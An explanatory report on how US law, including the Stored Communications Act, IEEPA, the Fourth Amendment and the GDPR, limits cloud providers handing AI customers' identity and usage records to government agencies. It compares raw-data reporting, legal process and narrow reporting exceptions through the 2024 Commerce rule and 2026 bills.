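# Legal limits on giving government agencies cloud customers' identity and usage data

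## What providers hold and who judges the risk

In cloud computing, a customer pays a provider such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud to use computers in the provider's data centers over a network. Under the most basic arrangement, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processing, storage or networking, and the customer runs the software it chooses. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent on a very large scale. Training an advanced model means adjusting it step by step against an enormous body of data, which can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Many developers cannot afford to build a data center of their own.

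Governments that want to know who is training powerful AI systems have turned to cloud providers, which own the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that these providers could act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks help police money laundering. Under some proposals, providers would send their customer records to a government agency, which would itself judge who poses a risk. Whether the law allows this depends a good deal on which records the provider sends and whether anyone already had reason to suspect the customer.

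### Three layers of data

Identity data shows who the customer is. It includes legal names, email addresses, telephone numbers, billing addresses, card and bank details, tax numbers, and sometimes a copy of a passport or other official document. Heim and colleagues also include the IP addresses from which users connect, because these show the users' rough location. For a training run, identity data links the computing to a company or person who can be held responsible for it.

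Providers hold more information about large customers than about small ones. In 2021, the US Commerce Department asked the industry what providers collect before opening an account. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reports commenters' reply that there was no uniform set of data, though providers normally require an email address and a means of payment. By contrast, an order for chips worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team, which may already investigate the buyer to make sure the seller will be paid.

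A provider's file on a company may contain little about who owns or controls it. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers obtain proof of incorporation and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. Providers would also record the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number of every beneficial owner, meaning a person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Identity data is also the easiest type of customer data to falsify, because customers can give false details or buy through a shell company.

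Usage data describes how a customer uses the service, excluding content. Its main part is the billing record, which shows which chips the customer used, how many, and for how many hours. Usage data also includes log-in times, the volume of traffic in and out of the data center, the traffic between machines, and power consumption. Customers can hardly alter the billing record, because the provider controls the hardware and meters its use.

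From the bill alone a provider can estimate how much computing a customer could have done:

operations ≈ number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilization

Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI that President Trump has since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to reach it, at 34 percent utilization (the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves). That is 129.6 million chip-hours. The estimate gives only an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run. A customer who bought that many hours may have trained one very large model or dozens of small ones, or may have trained nothing and used the chips to answer questions from the public.

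To tell these cases apart, the provider needs more detailed usage data. Large training runs tend to keep many chips busy at a nearly constant rate, send traffic between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little traffic with the outside internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists much the same signs. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often already collect such measurements to tune their services.

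Software trained on measurements from more than 3,000 jobs, in a data set from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field have mostly run the labeled jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and conditions in a real data center are messier. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that did about as well using power draw alone, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) holds that power alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modeling. The more cautious view is safer for live use, because the high accuracy figures come mostly from researchers' own test jobs. No classifier can make up for the fact that each provider sees only its own customers, and not the chips that a developer owns and runs itself.

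Usage data can itself be sensitive. A monthly record of the chips a company rents would give a competitor a fair idea of the company's spending and of when its next model might arrive. Heim and colleagues add that some fine-grained measurements could expose details of the customer's data, so the boundary between usage data and content is not entirely clear.

Workload content is what the customer stores or runs: code, training data, messages, and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). With access to it, an inspector could answer most of the questions that usage data leaves open, such as what kind of model the customer is building, whether the training data includes biological sequences, and whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

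Cloud providers have designed their services so that they generally cannot inspect or retain customers' code and data. Their terms of service typically let staff look at customer data only with permission, to maintain the machines, or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues reject any scheme that would give providers routine access to this material. They see some promise in trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor where a customer can prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated the technique for checking AI workloads in commercial service.

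### Two designs

In a raw-data design, providers pass customer and usage records to an agency, which judges the risk. In a provider-judgment design, providers assess their own customers and report only selected cases.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whatever they think of the customer, and must also use their own judgment to report suspicious activity. For cloud computing, the know-your-customer scheme of 2023 leans toward provider judgment. The government would write "high-risk" profiles, and providers would compare each customer above a computing threshold with them and report the matches. A customer might match by being on a US sanctions or export-control list, having money of unclear origin, connecting from a country of concern, or requesting far more computing than today's leading models need. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House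 of Representatives introduced in June 2026, is less strict. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

US export law already leaves some judgment to the industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Data centers must investigate their customers, including indirect ownership. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate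 parent has its headquarters and whether the computing supplied exceeds a set threshold. Data centers therefore need identity data to determine where a customer is headquartered and usage data to determine whether it exceeds the threshold.

The choice of design matters legally because it affects when the state gets the records. Suppose a provider has 2,000 customers above some reporting threshold, and five of them are doing something the government has good reason to stop. Under a raw-data design, the agency receives all 2,000 files, including 1,995 on people and firms that nobody has found grounds to suspect. Much of the law on government access to records instead requires an official to show some reason for wanting a particular person's file before getting it.

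When providers judge the risk, some harmless customers are still reported to the agency. If a provider's screening wrongly flags 5 percent of them, about 100 are reported, but each because someone looked at their case and saw a reason, however mistaken. The reporting threshold also matters. Heim and colleagues point out that very few customers of any provider can command enough chips to train a frontier model, so a raw-data scheme might cover a handful of large companies if the threshold is high, or a large part of the provider's business if it is low.

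Four kinds of law limit what providers may hand over:

- **Constitution.** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government, and courts have had to work out when it protects records that a business holds about its customers.
- **Disclosure statute.** The Stored Communications Act (SCA), which Congress passed in 1986, restricts when the service providers it covers may give customer content and records to the government.
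- **Data protection law.** The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the handling of personal data and its transfer abroad; it protects individuals, and puts far fewer constraints on data about companies.
- **Blocking statutes.** These laws, which several countries have, forbid people or firms to give certain information to foreign authorities outside approved channels.

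### Collecting, keeping and disclosing

Arguments about cloud oversight often run together three duties that a law can impose separately.

A duty to collect requires a provider to obtain information it does not already hold. If a provider now asks only for an email address and a card number, a rule requiring it to learn who owns the customer creates a new record. The rule may also require the provider to verify the answer, for example against a company register.

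A retention rule requires the provider to keep a record for a set time. Providers already generate usage data for billing and maintenance, but without such a rule they delete it when they no longer need it. The rule is mainly useful after something has gone wrong, when investigators want to know who trained a system and on whose machines.

A duty to disclose requires the provider to give the record to someone else. It can be a standing duty, which applies whenever certain facts occur, or it can arise case by case through legal process, such as a subpoena, court order or warrant. Heim and colleagues therefore treat record keeping and reporting separately. They write that in many cases a provider should hold the information internally and release it only under existing legal authority, while a very large training run might justify a proactive report.

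The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required providers to identify their foreign customers and verify who they were, retain that information, and report certain AI training runs to the department within 15 days of learning of them. In *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, Salgado and Litt (2024) objected to the reporting requirement, arguing that the SCA bars providers from giving such records to the government without legal process. Their argument does not apply to collecting or retaining the information.

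In Europe, the GDPR regulates the collection and storage of personal data as well as its disclosure. A provider with European users therefore needs a legal basis to collect an administrator's date of birth, and it needs to check separately whether the law allows it to give that information to the US government.

Lawmakers can impose duties to collect, keep and disclose customer information separately, though the single word "reporting" obscures this. For example, a legislature could require providers to identify the owners of every large customer and keep that information for five years, but require an agency to get a warrant before obtaining it. A duty to disclose owners achieves little without a duty to identify them, because the provider may have nothing to send except an email address.

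### An invented customer

A hypothetical company is registered in Singapore and has a Chinese parent company. The employee who administers its cloud account works in Frankfurt. The company rents 4,000 advanced AI chips for 60 days from a US provider, at the provider's sites in Virginia and Frankfurt. The provider bills it for 5.76 million chip-hours (4,000 chips × 24 hours × 60 days).

The provider's identity data would include the company's name and Singapore address, its means of payment, and the administrator's name, email address and IP addresses. It would include the Chinese parent only if the provider asked about ownership or the company volunteered it. A provider that relied on the billing address would identify the customer as Singaporean.

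The usage data would show the type and number of chips, the hours at each site, the administrator's log-ins, and how much traffic passed between the machines and out to the internet. Even if the company spent every hour on a single model, it would reach only about 4 percent of the 2023 executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations. This figure is based on an estimate that 10^26 operations take 129.6 million chip-hours, and it assumes similar chips and utilization.

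The provider's machines, in Virginia, Frankfurt or both, also store the company's code, training data and model weights, but nobody at the provider normally looks at them. The provider cannot tell from the bill whether the company is training one model, training twenty, or running a chatbot for paying users.

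## The case for sending agencies raw data

Supporters of a raw-data design think a government agency can judge which customers are dangerous better than a cloud provider can. A provider that rents chips to the hypothetical Singapore company can check the company's papers, its payments and the public sanctions lists. But an intelligence agency may know from an intercepted message that the company's Chinese parent works for the army, a fact that the provider's own records would not reveal.

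If providers send their records to an agency, officials can compare them with secret information without showing that information to the provider. The government could instead tell providers whom to look for, as it does with sanctions lists, but a front company that finds its name on a list learns that the government has identified it and can come back under another name.

Foreign hackers also avoid US surveillance by renting American servers. The servers give them a domestic IP address, and the National Security Agency may not monitor American networks, according to The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry*. In a January 2021 letter to Congress quoted by LexBlog, President Trump complained that hackers moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before officials could obtain it through legal process. The Bureau of Industry and Security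 repeated the complaint in 2024 and added that foreign resellers of US cloud services might not track who their customers were.

The problem with resellers is a reason to make them collect information, no matter who then holds it. The complaint about speed does support automatic reports, though more for AI than for hacking. A report that arrives two weeks later is useless against a hacker who keeps a server for an afternoon, but it could arrive while a large training run is still going, since those last weeks or months.

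A provider also sees only its own share of a customer's computing. According to Morrison Foerster, the export rule of November 2026 sets its threshold for Chinese and certain other customers at 12 million units of "total processing performance", counted at one data center or across linked ones. An Nvidia H100 chip has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators, and if the operators had no other such customers, none would cross the threshold. An agency with all three operators' records could count 2,100 chips if it could tell that the accounts belonged to the same company. Splitting the work this way would slow a single training run, because the machines must constantly exchange data, but it would have little effect on a company training several smaller models.

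Providers also have a financial interest in keeping customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the Singapore company's 60-day rental would earn the provider about $11.5 million. When the Commerce Department consulted the industry in 2021, some commenters warned that restrictions on foreign accounts would drive business to providers abroad. Supporters of agency judgment do not want companies with that worry to decide which customers look suspicious. Officials have no sales to lose, but they have a reason to be too suspicious, because the public will blame them if they miss a dangerous customer.

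### From hacking to AI

On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, an order against hacking that told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim applied the same idea, already common in banking, to advanced AI by proposing a know-your-customer scheme. They argued that the government could control rented computing more precisely than chip sales, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They also hoped providers' reports would warn officials of sudden advances in AI.

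Under that 2023 scheme, providers would have reported only high-risk customers above a computing threshold, which was set to exempt developers who were not working on the most advanced models. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Egan, Heim and other colleagues gave providers four jobs: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing the rules. They thought providers could do much of this with non-confidential information they already had, and they called balancing confidentiality against reducing risk a critical challenge. Supporters of a raw-data design can cite both papers on why computing is worth monitoring, but neither paper proposed sending the government a file on every large customer, and Heim and colleagues would mostly have left the records with providers.

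### The Commerce proposal of January 2024

Unlike the researchers, the Commerce Department also wanted reports on customers whom nobody suspected. Nover's *Enter the cloud wars* quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, who told Reuters that the United States already restricted exports of advanced chips, but China could rent the same chips in American data centers.

The proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), covers any US person offering IaaS, including resellers. It applies to services that a US person owns anywhere in the world, so the Singapore company's chips in Frankfurt would count along with those in Virginia. Providers would have to identify each foreign customer and its beneficial owners, defined as individuals who hold at least 25 percent of it or exercise substantial control over it. They would have to keep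 these files for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Each year, they would send the department a certificate describing their procedures, with figures such as the number of customers and of unverified foreign accounts, but not the files themselves.

The department would get records on particular customers mainly through section 7.308. Providers would have to report whenever they had "knowledge" of a transaction by or for a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Such activity includes finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up access, and spreading disinformation. The department would define the qualifying models in separate technical rules, so the proposal doesn't specify a number of computing operations. It uses the export-law definition of "knowledge", which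 includes awareness that something is highly probable.

The duty to report would not depend on the customer having done anything wrong. A provider would have to report a Canadian university training a large enough model, just as it would a front company for a foreign army. In one of the department's examples, a US company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, a project that starts out too modest to report becomes reportable when findings during training show that the model will be more capable than planned.

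The report would include the customer's name, address, owners, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including credit card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets. It would also list the IP addresses from which people used or administered the account, with the date and time of each access. The provider would give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and end dates, the model of the main AI chip, and how the developer protects its model weights. It would also have to list any security breach in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code. A provider could take the identity, contact and payment details from its own files, but it would usually have to ask the customer about past breaches.

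The provider would have to file within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. The department could then ask for more information about anything that raised national security concerns, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer. The proposal did not limit these follow-up requests to identity and usage data.

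Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a law firm's note, describes how the department could use what it learned. It could assess the risk that foreign hackers or AI developers were using a provider's services, recommend remedies, and restrict or ban accounts. To impose a ban, it would need reasonable grounds to conclude that a foreign person or country was using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, and training a powerful model would not be enough. The department also could not make a provider carry out the ban until 180 days after the decision, when many training runs would be over. Officials would learn of a dangerous run in time but could not stop it unless they used a separate power to review individual technology transactions.

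Under the proposal, a provider with an approved program for preventing abuse could obtain an exemption from the customer-identification rules, which were aimed at hacking, but no provider could obtain one from reporting AI training. The penalties would encourage providers to report in doubtful cases. A civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum fine for the Singapore company's rental, at the assumed price, would be about $23 million. An individual who willfully violated the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years.

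In response to comments about European data protection law, the department said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with international obligations. It said that either the law did not protect the information in question or an exemption applied. The department asserted this more than it argued for it, and providers would have needed to know which exemption they were relying on.

### What became of the proposal

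On April 29, 2024, the day public comment closed, Allison and Triolo expected final rules before the end of the year (*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, 2024). The Commerce Department did not issue them, and on January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders behind the proposal.

The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for only part of the proposed rule. That order was the source of the reports on AI training and of the requirement that foreign resellers verify their customers. The duties to verify foreign customers and keep records, and the power to restrict accounts, come from Trump's 2021 order, which the revocation left in place. IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute behind both orders, gives its powers to the president, and the Commerce Department can use only what the president delegates. To revive the AI reports, the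 department would need a new order or a strained reading of the 2021 one. The surviving part of the rule mostly requires providers to collect and keep information, so customer files would stay with them.

Even that part has not become law. AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and the rule does not appear in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a 2026 summary of the department's planned regulations. Its absence is weak evidence that the department has dropped the plan, because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade. But the summary does include several rules on foreign technology transactions, which are handled by the office that would have enforced this rule.

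The department has since turned to export licensing. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the November rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. Licensing also leaves the final decision to officials, but they see the records because a company has applied for permission. The rule does not require a report on every foreign customer who trains a large model.

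### The draft bill of January 2026

A 2026 draft U.S. House bill bearing the name of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have sent customer information directly to intelligence agencies. The Commerce Department would require IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would send the verification to the intelligence community and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks. That term comes from tax law and includes companies under Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean control. The Singapore company would qualify through its Chinese parent, regardless of what it was doing with the chips.

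Commerce would then work with the same agencies to determine whether the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity, and if so would have to ban it. Training an AI model would not by itself lead to a ban, although the draft's title refers to foreign entities training AI models. The draft covered fewer kinds of customers than the 2024 proposal, since a provider would report on a Chinese-owned company but not on a Canadian university. But it was broader in having no computing threshold, so it would have reached a Chinese-owned firm renting a single server.

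Gottheimer seems never to have introduced this text. The version dated January 11 has no bill number and a blank space for the committee. On June 30, he and the Michigan Republican John Moolenaar did introduce H.R. 9546, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026). Its official title concerns exceptions for notifications to the government about specified foreign entities.

Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* mistakenly attributes the January draft's mandatory customer checks to the June bill. Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) describes the June bill's reporting as voluntary. Within six months, the sponsor of the more demanding January draft had put forward a bill that leaves the first judgment to the provider.

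### The legal argument

Defenders of raw-data reporting can first cite IEEPA. Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the statute allows the president to regulate many transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The president can also require anyone to keep full records of those transactions and to furnish complete information about them before, during or after they take place. The statute does not require officials to suspect a particular customer before demanding this information. Whether this power overrides the SCA's restrictions is disputed.

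Defenders can also point to the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialed telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A cloud customer gives the provider its name and card number, and the provider measures its chip use for billing. On this view, the customer has no Fourth Amendment interest in either kind of record. The argument is much weaker for workload content, which customers store with a provider without expecting its staff to read it.

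Bank reporting is the precedent for collecting records in bulk. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that required banks, without a warrant, to report large domestic cash transactions. A report on a very large training run looks similar because a business would also be reporting a transaction based on its size.

The 2024 proposal also limited its reports to foreign persons, who have weaker constitutional protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents. Defenders can argue that a company in Singapore has no better claim to privacy in its American cloud bill, although the records may be in Virginia and the provider is American. But the argument does not cover everyone who would appear in a report. If the Singapore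 company hired an administrator in Chicago, the provider would have to list the date and time of every log-in by that person.

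## The case for legal process each time

Opponents of a raw-data design think an agency should see a customer's records only with a subpoena, court order or warrant for that customer. They object that under a standing reporting rule, the government never has to explain why it needs a particular file. They think that if the Commerce Department wants to know who runs the hypothetical Singapore company's account, an official should first have to give a reason specific to that company. They can make this objection while accepting that officials sometimes judge danger better than cloud providers do.

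### What legal process adds

The government needs a stronger reason to obtain more sensitive records. BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, described the usual requirements in its comment on the department's 2024 proposal. A subpoena is enough for basic facts such as a customer's name, address and means of payment. Other records about the customer require a court order, and content requires a warrant.

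A grand jury subpoena requires only that the records be relevant to an investigation. To get the court order, the government must show a judge specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation. A warrant requires probable cause, roughly a fair chance of finding evidence of a crime. Investigators could therefore subpoena the name on the Singapore company's account, but they would need a court order for detailed measurements of its chip use and a warrant for its model weights.

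Legal process also limits what the government receives. A subpoena for the company's payment records from March does not produce its log-ins or anything about the provider's other customers. A reporting rule requires the same details about every customer who qualifies, including details that will be irrelevant in most cases.

Each legal demand leaves a dated document with an official's name on it, and the provider has a copy. If someone later suspects an agency was looking into a journalist or a political opponent, a court or inspector can check what the agency asked for and why. When the agency already holds the data, the only trace of a search may be in its own logs.

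A provider that thinks a demand is too broad can ask a court to narrow or cancel it before handing anything over. If a rule requires automatic reports, the provider can challenge the rule in court, but it has no separate decision about each customer to contest.

In practice these protections can be weak. Investigators usually don't need a judge's approval to issue a subpoena. The FBI also doesn't need one to issue national security letters, which the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a nonprofit digital-rights group, listed among the lawful ways to get customer records. The SCA does not require the government to tell customers when it obtains their account records, and a court can forbid the provider from telling them. Customers who aren't told depend on the provider to object for them.

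Some members of Congress want to strengthen these protections. The Congressional Record shows the House taking up the NDO Fairness Act, a bill on such secrecy orders. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8966 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists another bill, from May 2026, that would ban certain uses of agency-issued administrative subpoenas to get customer records.

### What the commenters asked for

Five of six organizations that commented on the 2024 proposal objected that the SCA bars providers from sending such reports without legal process, and the sixth relied on other laws. The six disagreed about what the department should do instead.

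The Center for Democracy & Technology asked the Commerce Department to drop section 7.308, the requirement to report AI training, or to apply it only to companies not covered by the Stored Communications Act. The group supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but thought subpoenas and national security letters were the right tools. SIIA (2024), a trade group for software and information companies, wanted the final rule to say that providers have to disclose basic customer details only in response to legal process.

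The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human-rights groups, raised the same conflict. In its summary, *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), it urged the department to avoid harming civil society groups and marginalized people around the world, and did not propose another reporting system.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which represents cloud, data center and web hosting companies, went furthest. Its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked the department to withdraw the whole rule, including the identity checks, which it compared to dragnets. Its legal objection to those checks was that IEEPA does not let the department regulate purely domestic transactions. If the department kept the AI reports, the coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements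 about what they were training.

BSA would have accepted reports from the customers themselves. A foreign customer using a very large amount of computing, for example 10^26 operations, would notify the US government, and the provider would only check that the customer had done so. The provider would disclose nothing about its customer, but the government would rely on foreign developers to report themselves.

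Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed that providers report only the amount of computing and the type of infrastructure. Reports would cover customers in countries of concern who used 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Without the time limit, 4,000 chips like the Singapore company's would cross the threshold after about 3.7 years of continuous use, even if they only answered chatbot users.

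So neither BSA nor the Chamber ruled out a standing report. The Chamber's version would still have providers report customers whom nobody suspected, so it would need the legal justification that Voci asked the department for.

### Which customers the reports would cover

The proposal covered large AI models with "potential capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that nearly every large model fits that description. Ordinary coding models can already help people find and exploit software flaws. Because the proposal counted deception and disinformation as malicious cyber activity, it seemed to cover even models that could only produce text or images. i2Coalition said a model might qualify just by generating telephone numbers to dial. It also said providers would have to treat every foreign customer's work on any AI model as reportable.

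SIIA also objected to making providers report any transaction that "could result" in the training of such a model, since almost any purchase of computing could eventually do that. It asked the department to cover only transactions that did result in such training, and to exclude fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

These readings give little weight to the technical conditions that the department planned to publish later. A high computing threshold would have excluded nearly all the cases the commenters worried about. But in April 2024 the department had not yet published any conditions, and it planned to issue them as "interpretive rules", which agencies can adopt without public comment. i2Coalition argued that this would be unlawful because the conditions would create new duties. Providers faced fines and possible prison sentences under a reporting rule before anyone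 could say which customers it covered.

### Stores of identity documents

The proposal's identity checks were for foreign customers, but i2Coalition pointed out that a provider cannot be sure who is foreign without checking everyone. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that a driver's license would not be enough, because foreign visitors can get one. That leaves US passports, green cards and possibly birth certificates. Providers would probably keep copies to show auditors, including those of journalists' and dissidents' documents. The Center wanted providers to destroy an American customer's documents promptly after checking them.

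The Global Network Initiative warned that "troves of customer data" would attract hackers and government orders. BSA proposed that the department require providers to keep records for at most 90 days, instead of two years.

Collecting and keeping the documents creates the danger, so requiring a subpoena for each file would not remove it. A raw-data design adds to the danger by putting a second copy of some of the information in a government database. But investigators who depend on legal process need providers to keep good records, because they cannot use a subpoena to get a file that the provider has deleted. If investigators traced an attack to an account four months after it closed, a provider that kept records for only 90 days would have nothing to give them.

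### Customers leaving US providers

Foreign competitors of US providers would not have had to ask customers the same questions. SIIA expected some foreign customers to move to those competitors or to their own, less secure computers. Voci warned that new US government access to Europeans' data could strengthen European efforts to keep American cloud companies out of the market. The US government would also find it harder to watch customers who left, whether through reports or subpoenas.

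Nobody estimated how many customers would leave. The risk of losing customers is probably greater for identity checks on ordinary accounts than for reports on very large training runs, because a developer who needs 60,000 advanced chips has far fewer providers to choose from than someone who needs a web server.

Four of the six commenters also had a commercial interest in lighter requirements. BSA listed Microsoft, Oracle and IBM among its members, and the other three business groups said their members included cloud companies. Their forecasts of cost and lost business therefore deserve some caution. For example, SIIA estimated that identity checks could cost the industry $2.5 billion a year. It applied the 5.2 percent of revenue that US banks spent on know-your-customer compliance to cloud revenue, without showing that cloud providers would spend the same share.

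The objection about legal process is less open to this suspicion, because the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has no cloud business to protect, made the same argument.

### Finding people nobody suspects

Supporters of standing reports make the strong objection that an agency cannot subpoena the records of a customer it has never heard of. If five of a provider's 2,000 large customers are dangerous, officials can demand those five files only after another source has pointed to them. A report on every large training run could be what first alerts officials to the Singapore company.

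Legal process also works poorly when the government wants to know about something lawful. A Canadian university that trains a very powerful model has committed no crime, so there is no criminal investigation to support a court order or a grand jury subpoena. The department might use an administrative subpoena, but only if Congress had authorized one for that subject. Officials who want early warning of what new models can do, whoever builds them, would often have no lawful way to demand that information.

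The commenters doubted that mass reporting would find the right people. SIIA warned that "mounds of data" could overwhelm the department's enforcement staff. According to i2Coalition, the department expected to need only two full-time employees to monitor compliance. But the volume of reports depends on the threshold, and with a threshold of 10^26 operations, two people might be enough.

i2Coalition also cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a group of industry executives that advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers, and it warned that they would enlarge the market for stolen identities. That is good evidence about hackers, who can rent a small server with someone else's card. It says much less about a company spending tens of millions of dollars on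 chips, which a sales team would normally check.

Defenders of legal process can still point to other leads, such as intelligence reports, export-license applications and victims' complaints. These leads will miss some customers, but on this view the government should accept that, just as it accepts that police may not search every house on a street to find the one with stolen goods.

### The Davidson amendment

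In June 2026, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, tried to tighten the SCA through the annual defense bill. Their proposal, listed as amendment 1126 in the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026), would have required law enforcement to get a warrant for the contents of stored electronic communications. It would also have updated the disclosure rules for email and cloud data.

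The U.S. House of Representatives' *Email Privacy Act* (2026), which DelBene and Davidson introduced on May 22, contains the same warrant rule. The current statute lets agencies obtain communications more than 180 days old without a warrant, according to *Davidson Introduces Bill to Require Warrants to Access Americans' Emails* (2026), from Rep. Warren Davidson's office. The bill would close that gap and allow providers to tell customers about government demands unless a court forbids it.

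A federal appeals court required a warrant for email in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), but Congress has not written that rule into statute. The House passed a version of it in a 2018 defense bill, according to i2Coalition's *Statement On ECPA In NDAA (HR 5515) Passing*, but the provision did not become law.

Davidson's 2026 amendment never reached a vote. On July 21, the House voted 214 to 211 to adopt the terms for debating the defense bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* reports that those terms allowed 320 amendments, but Davidson's was not one of them.

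The Center for Democracy & Technology, SIIA, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the Chamber endorsed the Email Privacy Act. But the Act's warrant rule protects content, while the Commerce proposal mainly covered names, payment details, log-in times and the size of training runs. Even if the Act had passed, an agency could have obtained a customer's basic details with a subpoena.

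## The case for a narrow reporting exception

Some members of Congress want a narrow change to the SCA that would let a provider report a customer it suspects without giving officials everyone else's records. Suppose a sales manager learns that the hypothetical Singapore company's Chinese parent works for the army. The provider could tell the Commerce Department immediately, without a subpoena. The department, which might never have heard of the customer, could then use legal process to get the rest of the customer's records.

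Gottheimer and Moolenaar's Cloud Security Act is the main attempt to write a narrow reporting exception into law. *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026), a release from the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, argues that "extraordinary legal risks" now deter companies from giving the government customer content or records. Customers can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the SCA, so the risk exists, though "extraordinary" is the sponsors' word.

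### What the exceptions would allow

According to the U.S. House of Representatives' official record of the bill, it would change the SCA's definitions and its separate lists of exceptions for content and for records. The bill also refers to the tax code and to ECRA, the 2018 export-control statute. A June 2026 amendment to the annual defense bill has the same title and would change the same sections, so the two probably share their wording.

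The amendment needs separate exceptions for content and records because the SCA restricts their disclosure differently. A covered provider may not knowingly give a customer's content to anyone unless an exception applies. It may give records to a private company but not to the government. Today the provider could tell a chipmaker when the Singapore company's administrator logged in, but it could not volunteer the same fact to the Commerce Department. The new records exception would let it tell the department too.

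The content exception would remove a much stronger protection, since it could cover the company's code, training data and model weights, which investigators would normally need a warrant to demand. Providers would probably use it less often, because their staff rarely see content. An engineer might see some while fixing a fault, for example if the customer sent part of its training code with a request for help.

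Under the amendment, a provider's good-faith belief is enough to justify a report. Good faith generally requires that the belief be honestly held, even if it turns out to be wrong. A provider that reported the Singapore company because of a credible but false rumor about its parent could still be protected, but not one that invented a suspicion to get rid of a troublesome customer. This standard is far lower than the probable cause needed for a warrant, and no judge would review the provider's belief beforehand.

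The amendment also limits disclosure to what is reasonably necessary. To report that a Chinese-controlled company is renting restricted chips, a provider would need to send the company's name, what it knows about the owners, and the bill. It would struggle to justify adding the model weights or six months of log-in times for every employee. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, by contrast, had a fixed list of details for every report and let the department ask for more. Under the amendment, however, the provider would decide what is necessary, and a cautious company might send too much because it worries more about displeasing the government than a customer.

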